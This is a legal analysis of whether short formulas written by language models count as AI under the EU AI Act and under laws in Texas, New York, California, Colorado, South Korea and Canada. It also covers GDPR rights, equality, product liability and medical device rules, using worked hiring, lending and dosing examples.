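An electricity company might use a rule discovered by AI to choose which districts to disconnect when supply falls short. The rule would help prevent a wider collapse of the grid, so it would probably be a safety component. A rule that charged batteries when power was cheap would only save money, so the draft would exclude it.

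Suppose, however, that a fault in the battery rule could overload a line and cut off a hospital. Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. For products such as boilers, the European Commission applies both parts of this definition. Software that only makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently can be a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. For critical infrastructure, the Commission appears to require direct protection. One of its examples is a system that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but says the system is not high-risk because the link to harm is indirect.

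The same legal term therefore seems narrower for a power grid than for a boiler. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* reports that researchers and companies often criticise the definition as too narrow, because it may leave out uses such as managing customers' demand for power. A court could apply the second half of Article 3(14) to the battery rule, regardless of the final guidelines.

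The examples are also hard to reconcile. Under the draft, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check has no direct safety function. An operator who checks an anomaly may well be deciding whether to shut something down. An electricity company would therefore need to describe carefully what its staff do with the output.

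Lawmakers may widen the high-risk category. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission reviewed the high-risk list in May 2026 and decided it was too early to change it, but said it would monitor proposals to include systems that are integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. A scheduler that places jobs in a cloud data centre could fit that description, since a serious fault could interrupt services that hospitals and banks depend on. If the list were widened to cover such schedulers, Google would have to argue about whether its formula is an AI system.

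## Checking the definitions used outside the EU

Google uses its scheduling formula in all its data centres, including those in countries where the AI Act does not apply. Governments outside the EU have written their own definitions, and a program can be AI under one of them and ordinary software under another. The classification usually depends on a few words in the definition. Some laws cover systems that "infer", and others cover processes "derived from" AI. US federal policy excludes systems that follow only "human-defined rules", while a growing number of laws cover any computation that helps to decide something about a person.

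Hiring is a good case for comparing them, because each of these approaches applies to it somewhere. Suppose a hotel chain asks a language model for a program that ranks applicants for receptionist jobs by how well they are likely to do. The chain gives the model no records of past staff, and the model returns this formula:

$$\text{score} = 3y + 5l - 4s$$

Here *y* is the applicant's years of similar work, *l* is the number of languages they speak and *s* is the number of jobs they left within a year. A recruiter interviews the top ten, and the program rejects everyone else by email. An applicant with four years' experience, two languages and no short jobs scores 22. Another with eight years, one language and two short jobs scores 21. Nobody at the hotel chain chose the −4 in the formula. If the model had written −3 instead, the second applicant would have scored 23 and come out ahead.

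### Laws that cover systems that infer

Some definitions elsewhere resemble the EU's because other lawmakers also drew on the OECD's wording. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", and that definition has applied since 1 January 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law uses almost the same words.

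The hotel's program is harder to bring within the Texas definition than within the European one. The argument that inference can happen while a system is being built relies heavily on Recital 12 of the AI Act and on the European Commission's guidelines. Texas has no equivalent of either, so a court there would have only the definition itself, and the inputs that the hotel's program receives are job applications, not the prompt. But counting only the inputs a program receives when it runs would also exclude a trained decision tree, as it would in Europe, so the court would have good reason to read the definition more broadly.

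The history of the Texas law also helps a little. The original bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defined an AI system as the use of machine learning and related technologies "that use data to train statistical models". Nobody trained a statistical model for the hotel, so there would have been a strong argument that its formula fell outside that definition. Lawmakers then replaced the wording with "infers". They may only have wanted to match other laws, but a court can no longer require a trained model.

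A rejected applicant would gain little from winning this argument in Texas. The law's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context, so duties owed to consumers do not help her. The law also prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a hotel chain that accepted a model's formula without much thought has no such intent. The Council of Europe's convention would not help her directly either, because it binds only the states that ratify it.

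South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also belongs in this group, but it describes an AI-based system as one that infers *results*, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. The EU and Texas definitions refer to inferring *how to generate* outputs, and the Commission relies on those words when it places inference in the building phase. Without them, it is more natural to look for inference in the running program, where the hotel's formula only multiplies and adds. The Korean law treats hiring as a high-impact use, so a hotel in Seoul would have duties under it if a regulator counted inference in the building phase.

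The most important law in this group for an American employer is the Illinois Human Rights Act. It also defines AI by what a system infers, and it includes generative AI in the definition. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois employers have been liable since 1 January 2026 if their use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect. They must also notify employees when they use AI for such decisions.

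These duties concern an employer's *use* of AI, so an applicant has a second argument. Even if the ranking program is not AI, the hotel chain used a language model to choose its hiring criteria. Illinois's draft rules would require notice when an employer uses AI to influence or facilitate an employment decision, and the model's choice of −4 influences every ranking. The chain could answer that the model influenced its policy and not any particular decision. The final rules may determine whether that answer works.

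Illinois also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. An employer that lets a model pick the factors needs to check for this, since a model used to predict who will stay in a job could easily pick distance from home as one.

### Laws that cover processes derived from AI

New York City's definition is based on what a tool is derived from. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates automated employment decision tools, which it defines as any "computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must issue a simplified output, such as a score, that an employer uses to substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions.

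This wording fits a generated program better than "infers" does. The hotel's formula is a computational process, it produces a score, and it came from a language model, which is AI on any definition. The formula itself doesn't have to infer anything. In ordinary English, "derived from" covers both a formula written by a language model and a scoring model fitted to data, though the council was presumably thinking of the second, because employers in 2021 were not asking chatbots for hiring formulas.

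The phrase also covers much else. An analyst might see in a table of past hires that people with two languages stay longer, and write a rule giving them extra points. The analyst alone defined that rule, which would be at Level 0 on Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, but it is arguably "derived from" data analytics. One public comment on the city's first draft rule, in NYC Rules' *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), warned that the wording could extend to tools few people would call AI, and recommended removing "data analytics" and "statistical modelling".

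The city narrowed the definition in a different way. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines the four techniques together in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). They must generate a prediction or classification, such as an estimate of a candidate's fit. They must also be techniques for which "a computer at least in part identifies the inputs", their relative importance and any other parameters, in order to improve accuracy.

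The analyst's rule falls outside this definition because she identified the input and its importance herself. Transcribed rules, where the hotel's managers specified the formula and a model only coded it, would also fall outside it. When the model chose the formula, a computer running a language model identified all three inputs and all three weights.

An earlier draft of the rule would not have covered the hotel chain's formula. It applied only to techniques that refine their inputs and parameters through cross-validation, which means repeatedly testing a model on data held back from its training, or by using training and testing data, and nobody did either for the formula. DCWP dropped this condition, and Proskauer's *NYC Set to Enforce Law to Regulate Use of Automated Hiring Tools* (2023) lists the expanded definition among the material changes. The department probably did not have AI-written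 code in mind, but it removed the condition that such code was most likely to fail.

The chain's best remaining argument is that it is odd to say the model chose the weights to *improve* accuracy when it got no feedback on whether its formula predicted anything. But the chain asked for a ranking by likely performance, and the model can only have chosen the factors for their supposed value in predicting it. The better reading seems to be that the rule is about the purpose of the choice, not whether anyone measured the result, though no authority appears to have ruled on this.

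The rule is harder to apply when a person and a model share the work, as when a manager picks the three factors and the model supplies only the weights. "At least in part" probably covers a computer that does any substantial share of the job. A strict reader would say that the tool is outside the law because the rule lists inputs *and* their relative importance, and the computer did not identify the inputs. But that reading would also exempt the many regression models for which people choose the inputs and leave the computer to set the weights.

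Whether New York's law applies also depends on how much an employer relies on the score. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* quotes three alternatives: the employer considers nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The hotel chain meets the first because it turns away everyone below tenth place on the score alone. Regardless of who wrote the formula, if the recruiter read every application and gave the score less weight than her own assessment, the law would not apply.

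A covered employer needs an independent bias audit, has to publish a summary of the results and must notify candidates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then compares it with the share for the highest-scoring group. If 110 of 200 male applicants and 90 of 200 female applicants score above the median, the women's ratio is

$$\frac{90/200}{110/200} \approx 0.82$$

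An auditor can do this calculation without knowing who wrote the program. A newly written formula has no past results to audit, but the rule allows test data when there is too little historical data.

The law has been in effect since July 2023, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in enforcement.

California uses nearly the same definition for its own government. According to a California State Assembly analysis, which quotes the state's Government Code, an automated decision system only has to assist human discretion, not substantially assist or replace it. The code requires an inventory of high-risk systems at state agencies, including those used in employment. The definition doesn't require a computer to identify the inputs, so a state agency that used the hotel's formula to hire receptionists would have little room to argue that the formula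 isn't covered. The agency might even have to list the analyst's handwritten rule in the inventory.

In September 2026, California extended this definition to employers in general. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from using an automated decision system to break employment or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. Employers also may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other supporting information, and the employee must receive a written notice. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

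SB 947 defines AI as a system that can "infer", but it still belongs with the "derived from" laws because only the language model has to meet that definition. The program just has to be derived from the model. So if the hotel chain asked a model for a formula that picks which receptionists to dismiss, California could treat the formula as an automated decision system without deciding whether the formula infers anything.

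*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes these tools as "AI systems". The law is broader, since it also names statistical modelling and data analytics. It excludes calculators, but that exclusion can't extend to everything that calculates, as the hotel's formula does, because every program calculates and the law would then cover nothing.

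### A federal policy that leaves out human-defined rules

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It replaced a 2024 memorandum but kept the earlier guidance on what counts as AI. That guidance excludes robotic process automation, in which software repeats a clerk's routine steps, and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

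"Only" has the same effect here as "solely" in Recital 12. An agency could rely on the exclusion if it specified its own hiring formula and had an AI model write the code for it. If the agency used the hotel's formula instead, it would have to argue that approving a rule is the same as defining it, and that argument is no stronger here than in Europe.

As in Europe, a program that falls outside the exclusion is not automatically AI. It must also meet the memorandum's basic definition, which comes from a 2018 defence law and gives several alternative descriptions. The hotel's formula does not match the most familiar one, software that learns from experience. It might match another, software that solves tasks requiring human-like cognition, because human recruiters normally rank applicants. But a formula written by the recruiters would match that description equally well. The exclusion is therefore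 the main way to separate AI from ordinary software under the memorandum, and who defined the rules matters more than it does under the AI Act.

Under the same guidance, an agency cannot argue that a system is too technically simple to count as AI. A formula with three terms, for example, is not excluded just because it is short.

### Laws that cover any computation

Like Texas's law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined an AI system by what it infers, but the Colorado act never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which, according to National Law Review, avoids the term "artificial intelligence" entirely. The new law covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" if someone uses the output to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology must also materially influence an important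 decision in a listed area such as employment, lending or insurance.

The hotel's program qualifies under Colorado's law because it processes applicants' work histories and ranks the applicants, and the law lists ranking as a way of influencing a decision. The law protects job applicants who live in Colorado. The program would still qualify if a manager had written the formula in 1995. The law would also cover all five versions of the lender's scorecard, including the one the credit officer wrote herself.

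The exclusions confirm that lawmakers had more than machine learning in mind. One exempts spreadsheets that a person has to analyse, as long as they do not use machine learning or large AI models. Lawmakers would not have needed this exclusion if software without a model were already outside the law.

The hotel chain might try to use this exclusion by asking a language model to put the formula into a spreadsheet. The file would not call a model, so it arguably would not "use" one, even though a model wrote it. But the file would score and sort the applicants by itself, so it would be hard to argue that it requires human analysis. A spreadsheet that only listed applicants' details for the recruiter to compare would have a much stronger case for the exclusion.

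As a deployer, the chain must tell applicants in advance that it uses the program, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the program's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data, such as a two-year job recorded as a short one. She can also request a human review, which the chain must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs to understand the principal factors behind the score, which should be easy with only three, and must not simply defer to the score.

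The law treats a company that sells such a program differently from one that writes it for internal use. If the chain sold the formula to other hotels, it would become a developer and have to describe the kinds of data used to train the program, "to the extent known". The chain might truthfully answer that nobody trained the program and that it does not know what data its language model was trained on. A seller that kept the formula in a regeneration loop would also have to tell its customers about each update likely to materially affect the results.

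These duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), but a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises that January remains the compliance date.

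California's privacy rules on automated decision-making start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they also cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation, but only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. That means the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

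The hotel's recruiter may well meet this test for the ten people she interviews, but not for the others, because she never opens their applications. The rules would therefore cover the program's rejections, but only if the chain exceeds one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Colorado's law has no minimum business size.

The California rules cover a program regardless of who wrote it, but its origin can affect what a business must do to comply. Businesses must normally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person with the authority to overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for a tool that a business uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job when hiring, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The chain that took 3, 5 and −4 from a language model has no evidence that its formula works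 until it tests it, whereas fitting the formula to the records of past receptionists would have provided some.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The definition names rules-based systems as an example, so a department could not avoid the directive by showing that its program contains no machine learning or that a person wrote all the code.

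### The hiring program under each definition

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the employer had specified the same formula itself and used a model only to code it. Each answer assumes that the law applies to the employer.

| Law or policy | Deciding words | Does it cover the model's formula? | Strength of the answer | If the employer had specified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
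| Texas | "infers from the inputs the system receives" | Probably | Weak | No |
| South Korea | Infers results | Probably not | Weak | No |
| Illinois | Infers, or the employer's own use of generative AI | Probably | Moderate | Probably not |
| New York City | "a computer at least in part identifies the inputs" | Yes | Fairly strong | No |
| California, state agencies | "derived from" AI | Yes | Strong | Probably not, unless it came from data analytics |
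| US federal agencies | "only by human-defined rules" | Probably | Moderate | No |
| California, privacy rules | No human involvement | Yes, for applicants whom nobody reviews | Strong | Same answer |
| Colorado | "uses computation to generate output" | Yes | Very strong | Same answer |
| Canada, federal departments | "assists or replaces the judgment" | Yes | Very strong | Same answer |

Several of the less certain answers would become firmer if the chain had a model use records of past receptionists to search for the best formula. New York's condition about improving accuracy would then fit exactly, because the search would keep the weights that best predicted performance. In Texas, the chain would find it harder to distinguish its formula from a trained decision tree. The answers for Colorado and Canada would not change, and an employer there can tell that the law applies without knowing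 where the −4 came from.

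## Applying laws that do not ask whether AI is involved

The EU also has laws that apply to a program regardless of who or what wrote it. The AI Act imposes almost nothing on the version of the lending scorecard that the credit officer specified herself, because a model only turned her table into code. But the program still refuses an applicant who earns 12,000 and has paid late once, and data protection law gives that applicant rights against the refusal. Employment and equality law protect workers, and product law protects people injured by faulty software.

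### Decisions that no person makes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article doesn't mention AI. Scoring applicants on income and late payments is profiling, so all five versions of the lender's scorecard fall under the article if the lender refuses people without human involvement.

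The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

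The CJEU held that producing the score was a decision under Article 22, because lenders relied on it heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape the rules, and the bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated. A software company that used a generated program to score applicants for several lenders would be in SCHUFA's position.

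The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let applicants put their case to a human and contest the result.

A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an officer sign each decision. If she really reconsiders each application, the decision is probably not solely automated. If she almost always follows the score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that her signature won't help, although the judges were worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision, which doesn't arise when one lender does both.

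Lawmakers are revising Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that, under the European Commission's proposal, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise that kept the prohibition but clarified the contract exception, so that a lender would not have to show that the decision could *only* be made automatically. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the current article still applies.

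The same package could make a program's status as AI matter under the GDPR. Under one proposed clause, companies may rely on "legitimate interests", one of the six legal grounds for using personal data, when they develop or operate an AI system. Some governments objected that this would contradict the GDPR's technology-neutral design. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* reports that the Council moved the clause to a recital in May and put it back among the articles in September. If the clause is adopted, a lender that found a rule by searching past loans might want to call the result an AI system under the GDPR, after arguing the opposite under the AI Act. The lender would gain little, because data protection authorities already accept this ground for AI in principle.

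### What a refused applicant can find out

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

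The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The judges suggested that, for profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

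The lender can give its refused applicant the same explanation that it would owe her if the scorecard were an AI system. It can tell her that her late payment took off 13 points, that she would have got the loan without it, and that a higher income would have made no difference. An expert in the Austrian case listed the minimum information he thought the customer needed: her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. The judges did not adopt his list as a general standard, but the lender's table contains nearly everything on it.

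If the lender considers its points a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

But she will probably not learn where the 13 came from. The Austrian court had asked whether people are entitled to know the origin of the parameters, and the CJEU answered only in general terms, about how the company used the person's data. That answer covers the deduction for a late payment, but it does not clearly cover the fact that a language model suggested it.

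The table's origin also matters because Recital 71 of the GDPR says that companies should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling. German law, as quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, was stricter and let a lender use a probability score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data were relevant. The German court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR. A table found by searching past loans is easier to defend under the German standard than the officer's own table or one that a model made up, because nobody may have checked those two against real loans. However, the table found by searching is also the most likely of the three to be an AI system.

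The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers further rights. If a lender's assessment of a consumer *involves* automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give her views and have a person review the result. These rights apply even if an officer signs the decision, because the decision does not have to be solely automated.

### Rules for workers, and discrimination through a proxy

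The Platform Work Directive covers companies, such as food delivery firms, that organise work through apps. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive defines an automated decision-making system as one that uses electronic means to take or support decisions that significantly affect the people doing the work. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one doesn't require inference.

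Suppose a delivery firm asks a language model for a rule to decide who gets first choice of the busiest shifts, and the model returns

$$\text{priority} = a + 5e$$

where *a* is the percentage of offered orders that a courier accepted last month and *e* is the number of Friday and Saturday evenings he worked. A courier who accepted 90% and worked six of those evenings scores 120. Another who accepted 98% and worked one of them scores 103.

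The firm must tell couriers that it uses the rule, what the main parameters are and how much each one counts. It must tell them again before making changes that affect working conditions, which would be difficult for a firm that let a model rewrite the formula every night. Couriers can ask a person to explain a decision and can request a review. The firm must also evaluate the effects of its system at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If a program recommends closing a courier's account, a person must make the decision.

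The warehouse company that gives its best shifts to punctual workers would normally fall outside this directive because it is an ordinary employer, not a platform. If its manager wrote the shift rule herself, its workers would have to rely on the GDPR, national employment law and equality law.

Equality law applies to both companies. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The delivery formula doesn't use religion, but a Jewish courier who keeps the Sabbath can't work on Friday evenings. The number of evenings worked is therefore a *proxy* for religion, meaning a permitted fact that partly stands in for a protected one. The firm could argue that it needs staff at its busiest times, but it would also have to show that it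 needs a weight as high as 5. It may be unable to justify that number if it took it from a language model.

In a similar case in 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, found that the delivery company Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory. Deliveroo ranked riders partly by how reliably they turned up for booked sessions, without distinguishing those who were ill or on strike from those who stayed at home for other reasons. A claimant does not have to prove intent, and once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

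The EU's rules on lending are narrower. They prohibit discrimination in services by sex and by racial or ethnic origin, but leave age, disability and religion mostly to national law. Address is the classic proxy for ethnic origin, since some ethnic groups live mainly in certain districts. The German law quoted in the SCHUFA case barred companies from basing a score on address data alone, but a score that combined address with one other fact could still raise the same problem.

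### Liability when software injures someone

Product law matters most when a program can cause physical harm. For example, a lift's doors might close too fast and break a passenger's arm because a language model wrote the wrong speed into the control software. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and it is no defence that a model wrote the code. The passenger must show that the lift or its software was defective and caused the injury, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

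The maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about a speed that anyone could have read in the file. A court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker doesn't. A company that threw away its prompts and test results may struggle to defend itself. A company that keeps using a model to regenerate the program generally remains liable for defects in later versions that it controls.

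The directive would not help the refused borrower. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. She could claim compensation under the GDPR if the lender violated the regulation and harmed her.

### Whether unreviewed code can meet the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software sold in the EU. Most of its duties start in December 2027. A vendor will have to assess its product's security risks, remove known exploitable weaknesses, document the product and list its components. The lender's scorecard is exempt because the lender doesn't sell it. Kemper's *Bad vibes for vibe coding?* points out that the act also exempts cloud-based services and hobby projects, although Bristows describes it as covering all software.

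Lawyers disagree about what the act will mean for vendors that sell model-written code without reading it. The law firm Bristows finds it hard to see how these vendors could comply if such code makes up much of a product. For example, a model given a broad request may add outside software libraries that nobody at the company has checked. Bristows expects no conflict with the act when developers review the code and control what the tool may change.

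Kemper, a legal researcher in Germany, also thinks such code will mostly fall short, but she doubts anyone will notice. Most vendors will assess their own products, and they can ask the model to write the risk assessment and the technical documents too. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) argues that the rules concern outcomes and don't expressly require a person to do the work. She calls the result "vibe compliance" and expects liability after an accident to have more effect than the paperwork. She also considers human review indispensable, because automated tools miss too much. Models have become much better at finding security flaws since then, but her point about the paperwork still holds.

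Some of these worries depend on the size of the program. Kemper warns, for example, that models repeatedly invent the same names for libraries that don't exist, and that attackers then publish malicious software under those names. A four-line rule that imports nothing can't have this problem. But the act is about security, so a scorecard that complied fully could still be a bad one, for example by taking 13 points off for the wrong reason.

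### A sector that controls how code is made

Medical software has stricter rules. Suppose a model writes a program that recommends an insulin dose before a meal:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{c}{10} + \frac{g-6}{2}$$

Here *c* is the carbohydrate in the meal in grams, and *g* is the patient's blood sugar in millimoles per litre. For 60 grams and a reading of 10, the program recommends 8 units. But some meters use milligrams per decilitre and would show the same blood sugar as 180. If someone entered that number, the program would recommend 93 units, which could kill the patient.

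Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that recommends treatment for individual patients is a medical device, whether a person or an AI wrote the formula. The manufacturer must develop it according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation. Because a wrong dose could cause serious harm, the manufacturer must also involve an independent organisation, called a notified body, before selling the software.

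Manufacturers usually follow an international standard, IEC 62304, under which they write down what the software must do, test it against each requirement and control every later change. Testing against a requirement that fixed the unit and set a maximum dose would catch the error above. The standard also has a category for "software of unknown provenance", which includes earlier software without adequate records of how it was developed. Code copied from an AI chat that nobody kept a record of might well fall into this category. The manufacturer could still use it, but would have to specify what the code must do and consider how its failure could hurt someone.

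This is much closer to the AI Act's approach than anything in the GDPR is, because most of the work comes before the first patient uses the program. Ordinary lending software faces no equivalent requirements.

### What the officer's scorecard escapes

Article 35 of the GDPR is the closest thing to an advance check for the lender. Before the lender starts evaluating people automatically and making important decisions on that basis, it must assess the risks to them and plan how to reduce those risks. It must consult the authority only if a high risk would remain.

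The table compares the AI Act's duties for a high-risk scorecard with the rules that apply to the officer's own version. It leaves out banking supervision, which examines credit models mainly to keep banks sound.

| AI Act duty | Nearest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive | Very little |
| Telling people about the system | GDPR duty to inform | A clear duty when a person makes the final decision |
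| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | GDPR impact assessment | Routinely sending the results to an authority |
| Risk management | GDPR impact assessment | Testing against measures set in advance |
| Data quality | GDPR rule on accurate data | A duty to use representative test cases |
| Accuracy and security | GDPR rules on accuracy and security | A stated level of accuracy for the card |
| Technical file | GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance | Fixed contents, including how the lender designed the card |
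| Automatic logs | No direct counterpart | A general duty to record each use |
| Designed-in human oversight | Human review at the applicant's request | Oversight of people who never complain |
| Conformity assessment before use | None | The whole duty |
| Public registration | None | The whole duty |

Individual rights are a poor substitute for the missing checks because each applicant sees only her own case. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off from 0 to 9 points. An applicant who has never paid late and states an income of 6,000 now fails with 8 points, but would have passed with 10 if she had left her income blank. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income above 7,000 would have been enough, and she might never learn that leaving it blank would have worked too. Testing the whole scorecard before release could reveal this, but outside the AI Act no rule clearly requires the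 lender to do so.

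## Judging whether readable code deserves an exemption

The lender could test its two-factor scorecard completely in a few minutes, because there are only six income bands and three payment records to combine. If anyone can read the program and try every case, it seems odd that the lender should have the same duties as a company that sells a neural network. Set out as premises, the case for an exemption is this:

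1. The rules on high-risk AI exist because AI systems are opaque, can behave unpredictably and depend on data that may be flawed.
2. Short, deterministic code that people can read has none of these problems.
3. The rules are therefore unnecessary for such code, even if a model wrote it.

The Act has no such exemption today, so this is an argument about what lawmakers should do. If readable code brings the same duties as a neural network, firms also have no legal incentive to choose the version that is easier to check. Google chose code for its scheduler without that incentive, but a lender might need it.

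### What the Act's rules are for

The European Commission's explanations partly support the first premise. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission listed "opacity, complexity, dependency on data, autonomous behaviour" as characteristics of AI that can harm fundamental rights. Its 2020 white paper also mentioned unpredictability. Recital 72 of the final Act links the transparency duties to the opacity and complexity of certain AI systems, and Recital 67 links data quality especially to the training of models.

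But the recitals on particular uses give different reasons. Under Recital 58, credit scoring is high-risk because it determines people's access to money and to essential services such as housing, and because it may continue old patterns of discrimination. Recital 57 treats recruitment as high-risk because of its effect on careers and livelihoods. A refused applicant loses just as much when the rule that refused her is four lines long. The first premise therefore explains some of the duties much better than others:

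| Reason for regulating | Duties it mainly explains | Does short, readable code remove the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and complexity | Instructions, explanations | Mostly, for people who can read code |
| Autonomous behaviour | Human oversight | No, because the program still decides by itself |
| Dependence on data | Data quality | Only if no data shaped the rule |
| Effect on people's lives | Risk management, rights assessment | No |

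The same reasons can also lead to the opposite conclusion. The legal scholar Krönke, whom Hermanns and colleagues cite, argues that the Act should also cover complex rule-based systems because they can be as hard to understand as AI.

### What an auditor can do with code

The second premise has better support because an auditor can do things with a short program that are difficult or impossible with a large model.

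The simplest check is exact replay. If the lender kept the application and the right version of the program, an auditor can run the case again and get the same score of −8 for the applicant who earned 12,000 and had paid late once. She can then change the number of late payments to zero, keep everything else the same, and see the score rise to 13. A language model that scored the application directly might produce a different result on a second run.

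An auditor can also compare two versions of the program to see exactly who would lose from a change. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off from 0 to 6. Running both versions on all 18 combinations shows that only two results change. People who have never paid late now fail if they earn up to 3,000, or between 3,000 and 5,000.

*Static analysis* means examining code without running it. Software can trace which facts can influence the result, and if sex is not among them, the program cannot use it directly. This is more reliable than running test cases, since a rule about sex might apply only to a combination of facts that no tester tried.

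For the small scorecard, the auditor can simply try everything:

$$6 \times 3 = 18$$

This soon becomes impractical as programs grow. A scorecard with twenty factors and five bands for each has

$$5^{20} \approx 95 \text{ trillion}$$

combinations. At a million tests per second, a computer would need about three years to try them all.

There is a shortcut if the score is purely additive, meaning that the program only looks up points for each factor and adds them:

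$$S = p_1(b_1) + p_2(b_2) + \dots + p_{20}(b_{20})$$

Here $b_j$ is the applicant's band for factor *j*, and $p_j(b_j)$ is the number of points for that band. Moving from one band to another changes the score by the difference between two entries in the table, regardless of the other nineteen factors. The auditor can therefore check the effect of every factor from 20 × 5 = 100 entries. For example, to confirm that more late payments never help an applicant, she only needs to read five numbers in order.

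A computer can even count the passing combinations without listing all 95 trillion. If every entry is a whole number from −30 to 30, the total must lie between −600 and 600. The computer counts the ways to reach each total using the first factor alone, then updates those counts as it adds the other factors one at a time, which takes about 120,000 additions. But the result is a count of possible combinations rather than real people, and some of those combinations may never occur.

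One extra rule can spoil the shortcut:

```
if age_band == 1 and job_band == 4:
    score = score - 40
```

The effect of age now depends on the applicant's job, so the auditor has to check the 25 combinations of age and job. This is still easy, but if a model adds dozens of such exceptions, each involving several factors, she can learn little about how the program behaves from the table of 100 entries.

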